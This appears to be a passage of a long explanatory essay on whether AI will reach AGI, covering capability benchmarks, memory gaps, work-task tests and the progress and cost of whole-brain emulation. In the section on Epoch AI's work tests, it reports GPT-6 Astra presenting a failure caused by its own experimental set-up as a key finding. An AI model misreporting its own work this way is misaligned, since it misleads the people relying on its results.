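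Seven of the ten scores rose in about two years, but the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero. A language model's parameters normally don't change while people use it. It can use what you told it earlier in a conversation, but none of that carries over to the next one. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and call it perhaps the most significant bottleneck to AGI.

Developers have worked around the problem by enlarging the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so that a programmer can give it an entire codebase at the start of each session. They also connect models to search tools, which look up facts that the model can't recall reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make AI look more general than it is. Very long contexts are expensive, and they aren't enough for jobs that require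 weeks of accumulated experience. The researchers suggest that a real fix might be an extra module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it works.

In August 2026 the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its table is out of date. Other tests suggest that several rows would look different now, possibly including speed. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the 2026 model scored 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use and took about 40 minutes per task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

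### Does the average hide the gaps?

In an average, strengths can make up for weaknesses. An AI with full marks for nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90 per cent, even though it couldn't learn anything on the job. Hendrycks and colleagues point this out and recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a total that falls when abilities are unbalanced. It uses a family of averages:

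M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, each between 0 and 1, and lowering p makes the weakest abilities pull the result down more. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. It is undefined at p = 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. At p = −1, one very low score makes the whole result low. Fourati's final measure is the average of M(p) from p = −1 to p = 1. GPT-4 scores 7 per cent on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent.

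These figures depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A score of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, however good the model was at everything else, so Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth. If the replacement were one per cent instead, GPT-5's total would be about 36 per cent rather than 24. No test of memory is precise enough to determine which replacement is right.

Fourati also argues that 24 per cent is more realistic because it is close to GPT-5's score on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult test of abstract reasoning (between 10 and 18 per cent, depending on the version). But the two percentages measure different things, and other models soon scored much higher on ARC-AGI-2.

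Neither total measures how far away AGI is. Fourati's basic point still holds, because a job that needs all ten abilities will go badly if one is missing. Fourati calculated that raising GPT-5's memory score alone from 0 to 30 per cent would raise the new measure substantially. On this view, AGI could be one or two hard problems away, and those might take a year or several decades to solve.

### People and models on the same scales

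In September 2026, researchers published an extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index that compares models directly with people. The original index gives each model a single number, but no single ranking can fit both people and models. Most people get nearly everything right on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite.

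The extended index works in much the same way, but gives every test-taker four abilities and every benchmark four weights, which show how much the benchmark draws on each ability. To predict a score, the researchers multiply each ability by its weight and add up the results. This sum replaces the single capability in the original formula. The S-shaped curve now starts at the score that guessing would produce, such as 25 per cent on a test with four options per question.

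The calculation includes nine groups of human test-takers, among them average humans, skilled generalists, experts in a field and committees of experts. The researchers derived the four abilities from the calculation rather than choosing them in advance, then named each one after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Ability | Benchmarks that define it | The best models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
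| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions, very hard mathematics | Ahead of every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as freelance projects and software changes | About level with skilled generalists |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably ahead of average humans, behind experts |
| Older question answering | Early question-and-answer benchmarks | Behind people, but only older models have taken these tests |

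The version with four abilities was far better than the version with one at predicting scores the researchers had held back. This supports the sceptics' premise that intelligence has several dimensions, at least in comparisons between people and machines.

The models' lead in science overstates their scientific ability, because the benchmarks mostly reward wide recall. Every model on that scale since 2023 is ahead of all the human groups, but the chatbots of 2023 were plainly not better scientists than a committee of experts. On one set of chemistry questions, experts got 43 per cent and the best model got 81 per cent.

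The bigger problem is that only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six. Many different sets of abilities and weights fit so few scores equally well, and at first the calculation gave different answers each time it ran. To get consistent answers, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at all four abilities, that a committee is at least as good as any of its members, and that a company's new model is probably better than the one before.

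Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed people differently. In those four, the best models were still behind average humans in fluid intelligence and were about to overtake every human group at agentic tasks. Both placements fit the scores equally well, so we can't tell from the index whether models have passed the average person at abstract puzzles.

The formula also lets strength in one ability compensate for weakness in another, which a sceptic would dispute. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation never reached a stable answer. The index therefore leaves open whether a single missing ability is limiting the models.

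### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI is a series of tests meant to measure how well a system learns something new. In the first version, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few examples of coloured grids that change according to some rule, then applies the rule to another grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles doesn't help. AI systems took about five years to do well on it. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. By December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6 per cent on the new version, and a system that refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 54 per cent, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests.

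ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small computer games that have no instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two leading models from the spring of 2026 scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. The models often identified what one action did but failed to work out the general rule, or mistook the game for a different one from their training data.

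Later that year GPT-6 Astra almost completed the test when given extra memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent under standard conditions and 99.9 per cent with the extra memory. About 500 members of the public had played the games earlier, and with the extra memory Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency, because it thought an AI might solve the games but would have to explore much more first.

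Under the standard conditions, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. With the extra memory, it also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and software condenses the older parts of a long session. The extra memory mattered much more than reasoning effort. Astra scored 17.5 per cent on the "low" effort setting and 62.7 per cent on the highest without the extra memory, but at least 96.7 per cent on every setting with it, even with reasoning switched off.

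This kind of memory is probably a "contortion" by Hendrycks and colleagues' standards, since Astra's parameters stay the same throughout. It was still enough for Astra to learn the games in fewer moves than people. But the games don't take long to learn. The human players attempted about nine in a 90-minute session, whereas someone in a new job goes on learning for months. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

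### Easy questions about pictures

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for easy questions that AI gets wrong. (The lead author is Oran Kelly, not Kevin Kelly, author of the 2017 essay.) One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. Every question is one that at least one model from earlier in 2026 got wrong at least once. Four people tried one question from each group, and the researchers dropped the group if fewer than three answered correctly.

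They then gave every question to 18 models, most of them newer, six times each. The best five were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. The people were right on 91 per cent of the questions they tried, so the best models did better than a typical person on an exam designed to make models fail.

Kelly and colleagues are more interested in consistency. They calculated how often a model would get all four variants right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. The top five models averaged 86 per cent on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92 per cent, while a small, fast model from Google scored 19 per cent.

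The exam shows that models are inconsistent, but not that they are less consistent than people, because nobody gave people the 16-answer version. Someone with an independent 91 per cent chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right only about 21 per cent of the time. That estimate is probably too low, because mistakes tend to cluster on particular questions. Assuming independence would also give GPT-6.2 Astra 70 per cent instead of 92.

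It does show a pattern in the models' mistakes. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, usually by miscounting objects or misjudging a position or direction. People found the visual questions easiest and were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The models were consistently weak in an ability that nearly every sighted person has, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument that isolated strange errors prove little does not apply here.

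The weakness is shrinking, though. On the visual questions, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31 per cent by the 16-answer standard, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, 62 per cent. OpenAI's models rose from 74 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 90 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Paid work

Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). By AGI, he means an AI that matches most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He says the model's weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts.

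One way to find such weaknesses is to give AI whole jobs. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. A reader's comment on a post by Epoch AI gives some of the original results. The test covered 240 projects in 23 fields, and the best AI succeeded on 2.5 per cent of them. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7 per cent, although Hendrycks and colleagues gave it a score of 57 per cent. In almost half of the failures, the AI finished the work but not to a professional standard, and in over a third, the work was incomplete or malformed.

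A little over a year later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent of the projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21 per cent.

Gradual improvement in ability can produce a jump like this. Suppose that a project has ten parts and fails if any of them goes wrong. Raising the success rate on each part from 69 to 91.5 per cent raises the success rate on the whole project from about 2.5 to about 41 per cent. So AI systems can make a lot of progress while still scoring near zero on whole jobs, and such a score isn't good evidence that success is far away.

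Epoch AI ran a similar test, giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, each meeting 65 per cent of the criteria on average. An employee who handed in the same work would have had to redo it. Hong and colleagues warn that the scores don't mean the models are 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier criteria.

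The failures had more to do with judgement than knowledge. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on some AI models and gave them so little room to respond that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as a key finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused the problem. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, whereas a human designer drew a simple one.

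The results from November were similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 scored about 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

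GPT-6 Astra's results are the best evidence that AI systems still lack some human abilities. The model learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people did but failed at ordinary office work, so the games must leave out some of what makes an employee useful.

### What closed the earlier gaps?

If sceptics are right that scaling can't supply the missing abilities, we should look at how models acquired the abilities they used to lack.

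| Gap | Before | After | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | GPT-4: 0 out of 10 | GPT-5: 7 out of 10 | Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning |
| Learning unfamiliar games | GPT-5.5: 0.43% | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7%, or 99.9% with extra memory | New training, then added memory |
| Easy questions about pictures | Claude Fable 5.1: 31% | Claude Fable 5.2: 62% | New training, with little help from longer reasoning |

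Hendrycks and colleagues don't say why GPT-5 reasons so much better than GPT-4, but GPT-5, unlike GPT-4, is a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. Kelly and colleagues show how much reasoning can matter by varying how long a model reasons. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of Google's faster models, scored 45 per cent by the 16-answer standard when it reasoned at length and 8 per cent when it didn't reason at all. A small amount of reasoning produced most of the improvement.

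Longer reasoning apparently doesn't help much if a model has misread a picture. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon, a larger Google model, from low to high effort raised its score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 55 to 98 per cent, but its score on visual questions only from 67 to 70 per cent. The improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 must therefore have come mostly from changes to the model itself.

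The game results are harder to explain. Extra memory raised Astra's score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, but Astra was already far ahead of GPT-5.5 without it. OpenAI credits Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), but that doesn't show how much each contributed. Tools may also help close gaps. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, Astra wrote a small set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added others for combat and for predicting where the patrols would go.

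Models have also improved at games that weren't designed to test AI. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling with *Slay the Spire*, a commercial strategy game, to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty.

None of the gaps in the table clearly closed through scaling alone, and for two of them we can identify something else that helped. This supports the sceptics if scaling means doing more of the same. But AGI doesn't have to come from scaling alone. Developers have added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, memory and tools in quick succession, and each has helped with many tasks at once. The sceptics' argument works only if the remaining gaps persist despite all of these methods and any that researchers invent next.

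Long-term learning is the best candidate for a gap like that. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it, and the improvements since then have come from better note-keeping rather than from models that change with experience. Better notes may be enough, since people with poor memories manage many jobs by writing things down, but it seems unlikely that someone could learn a skill like riding a bicycle that way.

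The models' gains were also uneven, and the best model at one kind of work is still not necessarily the best at another. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but was behind Fable 5.1 on the software index.

### Abilities that nobody has tested

A sceptic can reply that gaps close only after somebody has turned them into a test, which shows developers what to work on, and that abilities nobody has thought of, or that are difficult to grade, do not improve. The history of ARC-AGI is consistent with this, since ARC Prize has had to design a new version each time models caught up with the old one. Kelly and colleagues began their list of question types with mistakes that people had posted on social media, so it covers only failures that someone had noticed and found funny or shocking. Kinniment,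 Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in a METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that testing is also becoming more difficult as models improve.

AI can be tested on a whole job without a list of the abilities the job requires. If designing a building or editing a video requires some ability that has no name, an AI without it will do the job badly and score poorly. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index therefore reflects any unnamed abilities that those projects needed. A sceptic who can't name a missing ability should at least be able to name a task that AI will keep failing without it, because otherwise no result could count against the claim that an ability is missing.

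Sceptics can name tasks that AI systems still can't do, and the tasks in Epoch AI's test are a reasonable place to start. But Hong and colleagues have already had to drop basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that task.

Tests of whole jobs also miss some abilities, because they favour work that someone can do alone at a computer and hand in as a file. Physical skill is the most obvious omission. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave movement and touch out of their definition of AGI, and Mollick's definition excludes both the physical world and dealing with other people. An AI could meet either definition without being able to load a dishwasher, so the slow progress in robotics that Moravec's paradox predicts wouldn't prevent it from counting as AGI.

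Working with people over a long period is harder to set aside as a separate problem. A good manager learns over months of meetings which colleagues need encouragement and which ones exaggerate. This is cognitive work by almost any definition, and it depends on long-term learning, which models have so far lacked. A fair test would put an AI in the job for a year, but its developer would probably replace it with a newer model before the year ended.

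## How close is anyone to emulating a brain?

The sceptics' argument from the brain starts with the premise that nobody can emulate a human brain now, or will be able to for many years. The first part is plainly true, because nobody has fully emulated even a worm with about 300 neurons. Whether emulation will remain out of reach for many years depends on what has held researchers up and how quickly they can get past it.

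### What counts as an emulation

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying an entire brain into a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress since then and keeps the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, while an emulation produces them by copying the brain's inner workings down to some chosen level of detail.

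Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if you asked it about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or say that it didn't remember.

Researchers have to do three things to emulate a brain:

- **Map its structure.** They preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people proofread the result, looking for places where the software has split one neuron in two or merged two into one. The finished map of neurons and their connections is a connectome.
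- **Record its activity.** This requires a living animal. Researchers either insert electrodes or alter the animal's genes so that its neurons glow when they are active.
- **Build and check a running model.** Researchers write equations for the neurons, connect them according to the map, and adjust them until the model's activity resembles the recordings. Then they test the model on recordings they held back, or give it a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

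The 2008 roadmap lists eleven levels of detail at which someone might copy a brain. The coarsest levels cover whole brain regions and the links between them. The middle levels cover networks of individual neurons, then the electrical behaviour of each neuron's parts, then the chemicals inside the neuron. The finest levels go down to proteins, single molecules and quantum effects. Most of the experts Sandberg and Bostrom consulted guessed that one of the middle levels would be enough.

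The amount of computation an emulation needs depends heavily on how much detail it simulates. In a popular simple model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, each incoming signal raises or lowers a voltage, which gradually returns to its resting value. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. A computer needs only 4 to 40 arithmetic operations to simulate a millisecond of this neuron's activity. Modelling the channels that let sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane takes hundreds of operations or more per millisecond. Simulations of individual atoms can usually cover only billionths of a second. Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can show how much detail a faithful emulation needs.

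### Why a wiring map is not enough

An electron microscope shows where two neurons connect, but very little about what happens there. It mostly can't show which receptors a synapse has, and it gives only limited clues about which chemical the synapse uses or whether the synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. Modellers often have to guess a connection's strength from the number of synapses in it.

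Signals also travel outside the wiring. Neurons release neuropeptides, small molecules that can drift to other cells and change how they respond for seconds to hours. The worm *C. elegans* has more than 300 of them. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't flow as the connectome predicted, because of such chemical signalling. Some neurons also communicate through gap junctions, electrical connections about two nanometres wide that connectomes often miss. Glial cells, which support neurons and can influence their signals, may matter too.

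Brains also change as they learn. Synapses can strengthen or weaken within minutes, and neurons grow new branches over days or weeks. A connectome is a snapshot that leaves out the rules for these changes, and a model without those rules can't learn.

It isn't clear how much of this detail an emulation would need. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation* mentions a 2026 study in *Science* by Lin and colleagues. A hibernation-like state removed about half the synapses in the mice's hippocampus, a region important for memory, but their memories survived. Perhaps an emulation could leave out a lot of detail and still work, or perhaps the memories depend on something that a wiring map doesn't show.

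Recordings of activity can fill only some of the gaps. If a neuron receives signals from two others that always fire together, connection strengths of 1 and 3 have the same effect on it as strengths of 2 and 2, so researchers can't determine which is right by watching the three neurons. They would have to silence one of the inputs and see what changes.

Testing every pair of neurons this way would be hopeless. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, which makes nearly 20 billion ordered pairs, but only about 0.01 per cent of those pairs share a synapse. If neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, researchers need to test only about two million pairs. That assumption is risky, at least in worms, because neuropeptides can carry signals between neurons that share no synapse.

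### The worm

In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first connectome, a 340-page description of the nervous system of *C. elegans*. The work took about 15 years. Computers of the time couldn't handle the images, so the team traced neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. They also had to combine slices from several worms. Later studies found that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

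Volunteers and scientists have been building OpenWorm, a model of the worm, since 2011. It can crawl, but it can't yet do most of what a real worm does, such as learning to avoid a harmful smell. A Chinese model from 2024, BAAIWorm, zigzags towards an attractive chemical using 136 simulated neurons and 96 muscles, with feedback from its simulated surroundings. Its neurons also tend to be active together in the same combinations as a real worm's. But its makers chose the properties of its synapses to reproduce the activity of real worms, so this similarity is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it may seem.

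Forty years after White and Brenner's map, the worm *C. elegans* still has no validated emulation, and critics of brain emulation often point this out. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), replies that worms are unusually hard to record. A crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons, and only for minutes at a time.

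This is a reasonable explanation, but it also supports the sceptics. Schons estimates that a single computer chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as a worm has. Computers have become vastly faster since then, but that hasn't produced a working emulation of a worm, because researchers lacked the data.

In 2024, Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring between neurons, and could predict a worm's neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Their results suggest that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A model that used the wiring might need fewer, though nobody has shown how many.

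### Fish and flies

Young zebrafish have about 100,000 neurons and are transparent, so they are much easier to record. For ZAPBench, researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours while showing it moving patterns and flashes of light. They then preserved and imaged the same fish's brain, and expected to finish its connectome in 2026. This combination is rare and valuable because it lets modellers check whether a brain's wiring explains its own activity. But the recording has only about one frame per second, and this kind of imaging is roughly a hundred times too slow for the fish's fastest neurons.

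Fruit flies are harder to record, because air-filled tubes in their brains scatter light, but their wiring is better known. The FlyWire consortium published the connectome of a female fly's brain in 2024, after 33 person-years of proofreading. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of the roughly 166,000 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord, and called it the largest brain map to date.

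Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a working model in 2024. They used more than 127,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, set each connection's strength in proportion to its number of synapses, and used earlier work to predict whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. The only number left to adjust was the strength per synapse, which they set so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would strongly activate a neuron that extends its mouthparts. They then used the model to predict the effects of activating or silencing other neurons. The predictions matched experiments on real flies in 91 per cent of 164 cases.

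The model by Shiu and colleagues is the best evidence so far that wiring explains a lot of behaviour. They couldn't have fitted 164 results by adjusting one number. But they mainly tested feeding and antenna-cleaning, two simple behaviours whose circuits were already well understood. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas a real fly's brain is always active. The model also has no gap junctions or learning, and it largely ignores neuropeptides.

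Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used a different method for the fly's visual system, also in 2024. They took the connections for a simulated network from wiring data but didn't know their strengths, so they trained the network to detect motion in film clips, much as engineers train an AI model. Its neurons then responded in many of the same ways as real ones. For example, cells that detect movement in a particular direction in real flies did so in the model too. Knowing what a circuit is for can therefore make up for some missing recordings. This will be harder in the parts of a human brain that do many jobs at once, or whose job nobody can state precisely.

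In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems gave a simulated fly brain a body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a model with 139,255 neurons controlling a virtual fly that walks, turns and grooms its antennae. It can't form memories, because nothing in its brain changes with experience. Nexithon Technologies also credits it with "91% behavior accuracy", but this appears to be the score from Shiu's earlier study, which had no simulated body. (Shiu owns shares in Eon and co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues disclose in their online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.)

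It is also hard to know how much of the walking came from the copied brain. The neurons that move a fly's legs are in its nerve cord, which the FlyWire brain map leaves out, so other software presumably had to turn the brain's commands into steps. Engineers had already made virtual flies walk realistically using ordinary AI networks without a connectome. A good test would be to scramble the copied brain's wiring and see which behaviours disappear. The new male map includes the nerve cord, so researchers could also try adding a copy of it to the simulation.

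### Mice and people

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped in detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the whole. The MICrONS consortium, which published the map in 2025, first recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the mouse's neurons over several days. It then imaged the tissue, and software found some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have proofread only about 2 per cent of the neurons.

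A brain model can match one set of measurements and still have the wrong mechanism. In 2020 Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute published a model of a piece of mouse cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. They adjusted it to match recordings from real mice, and other scientists later confirmed some of its predictions about how the cortex is wired. But in 2023 another group found that it didn't reproduce a different measure of electrical activity until they changed the strengths of some connections and added feedback from other areas.

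Researchers can also predict brain activity without copying the mechanism that produces it. Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on recordings of neural activity in mice watching films, and it could then predict how their neurons would respond to new films. They didn't use a connectome, so the model is a simulation rather than an emulation. It could be very useful to scientists, but it wouldn't show that anyone had copied a mouse's brain.

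The largest comparable map of human brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre, about 0.00007 per cent of a brain, which surgeons removed during an operation for epilepsy. The sample contains about 16,000 neurons, as well as other cells, and 150 million synapses. The original release included 104 proofread cells.

Yet in 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. The model ran on about 14,000 graphics chips at around a hundredth of the speed of a real brain. The researchers estimated its wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, which Schons says is five to ten times too few. Activity in the model's cortex correlated at 0.75 with a real brain scan, but they had adjusted the model to match that scan. The project shows that computers can handle 86 billion simple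 neurons, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to connect them.

Neuron counts are therefore a poor measure of progress. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a proposal to judge brain models by the quality of the measurements behind them, including their detail, completeness and currency. Mapping every synapse in a human brain is far beyond present technical and economic limits, so the researchers who made the proposal expect modellers to combine detailed maps of small areas with coarser scans of the whole. In November 2026, researchers at Stanford announced plans to train a digital twin of the human brain on data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes that questions remain about whether the twin is feasible and what it would be useful for.

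### Markram's ten-year promise

People have been too optimistic about emulating brains before. In 2005 the neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which aimed to rebuild a rat's cortex in a computer. In a 2009 talk he said that scientists could build a model of a human brain within ten years. The European Union backed the idea in 2013 with the Human Brain Project, which Markram helped lead. Its planned budget was about €1 billion over a decade.

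In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to how the project was run, and many of them thought it was far too early to simulate a human brain. After a review, Markram lost control of the project, and it shifted towards brain atlases, software and computing services for other researchers. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

Blue Brain produced a model of 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses in the rat's cortex. Because the team had no connectome to work from, it placed computer-generated neurons in a virtual block of tissue, connected them where their branches came close together, then removed connections until the number of synapses matched that in real brains. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the result is realistic only in a statistical sense. A model can have the right number of synapses and still connect the wrong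 neurons.

Sceptics can fairly cite Markram's promise as a reason to distrust confident dates. It is weaker evidence against the current approach, because Markram tried to build a large brain when the worm's connectome was still the only complete one. Researchers now want to measure the wiring first and show that their methods work on small animals.

### What would a map cost?

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a large research charity, published an estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain. Schons gives the figures as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, and the whole project could take 17. Divided among 70 million neurons, the proofreading comes to $100–300 each. (Zanichelli and colleagues cite a vaguer proofreading figure of "upwards of $1 billion".)

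Some neurons cost even more to proofread. The nearby branches of one large neuron in a mouse's cortex take about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour.

The cost per neuron matters so much because there are so many neurons:

| Cost per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $21 billion | $26 trillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | $700 million | $860 billion |
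| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | $700,000 | $860 million |

The price of mapping a connectome, including imaging, has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 per neuron for recent maps of small animals, in today's money. If the price fell steadily from 1986, it halved about every five years, and at that rate it would take another 35 years or so to reach $1. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects that it will reach about $1 by 2030.

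That would be a dramatic break from the long-run trend, but there is some evidence for one. In 2018 researchers took about 11 hours to reconstruct each fly neuron. By 2021 software did most of the tracing, and proofreading each neuron took 19 minutes. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, an AI system that proposes ways to join fragments of neurons, then uses a second model to reject combinations that don't look like real neurons. Its developers reported that it made proofreading 84 times as productive on high-quality images of mouse tissue.

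If PATHFINDER did as well on a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's estimate for proofreading would fall from $7–21 billion to about $80–250 million, or $1.20–3.60 per neuron. That is about what imaging would cost. But nobody has tried it at that scale, and damaged or missing slices cause many of the errors that people have to fix.

Other researchers are trying to make the images easier to trace. In expansion microscopy, they soak brain tissue in a polymer like the one in nappies, which swells it to up to twenty times its normal width. Ordinary light microscopes can then show synapses otherwise too small to see. They can also stain particular proteins, which reveals some of the chemical information that electron microscopes miss. The nonprofit E11 Bio makes neurons produce different combinations of 18 proteins as a kind of barcode. In principle, 18 proteins allow about 262,000 combinations, so software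 can often recognise a neuron again on the far side of a damaged slice. In a test on mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate.

Schons thinks these advances make it possible to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, though later in the same essay Schons puts the cost of the first map in the "low hundreds of millions". The technology also has new funding. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose lab took 21 million images for the fly connectome, is working to make the method available to more biologists.

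Proofreading a human brain would still cost roughly $100–300 billion, at $1.20–3.60 per neuron. Imaging it with electron microscopes would also be a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so imaging one in the same time would take 48,000 microscopes. At $0.5–10 million each, they would cost $24–480 billion. The images would fill at least two zettabytes before compression, more than a tenth of the world's digital storage in 2025. This is why optimists hope that expansion microscopy or X-rays will replace electron microscopes.

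### Recording a whole brain

Researchers can take their time mapping a dead brain, but they have to record neural activity as it happens. Nobody has yet recorded at least 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time.

The best recordings from mice cover about a million neurons twice a second, or two million measurements a second. Schons estimates that recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second would require 14 billion measurements a second. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* says the capacity to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, a full recording of a mouse brain would be about 55 years away, and one of a human brain about a century away. These estimates may be optimistic, because brain tissue scatters light, which keeps microscopes from picking out single cells more than a millimetre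 or two below the surface.

If emulation needs complete recordings, the sceptics are right that a human emulation is many years away. Optimists hope to do without complete recordings of larger brains. They want to collect complete data from flies and fish, learn rules that predict how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules, and apply those rules to maps of larger brains. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats this as a separate problem from scanning and calls it "functionalization". Shiu's fly model is an encouraging start because it needed so little adjustment. Schons thinks the approach has great promise but calls it speculative, and rules learned from flies may not carry over to mammals.

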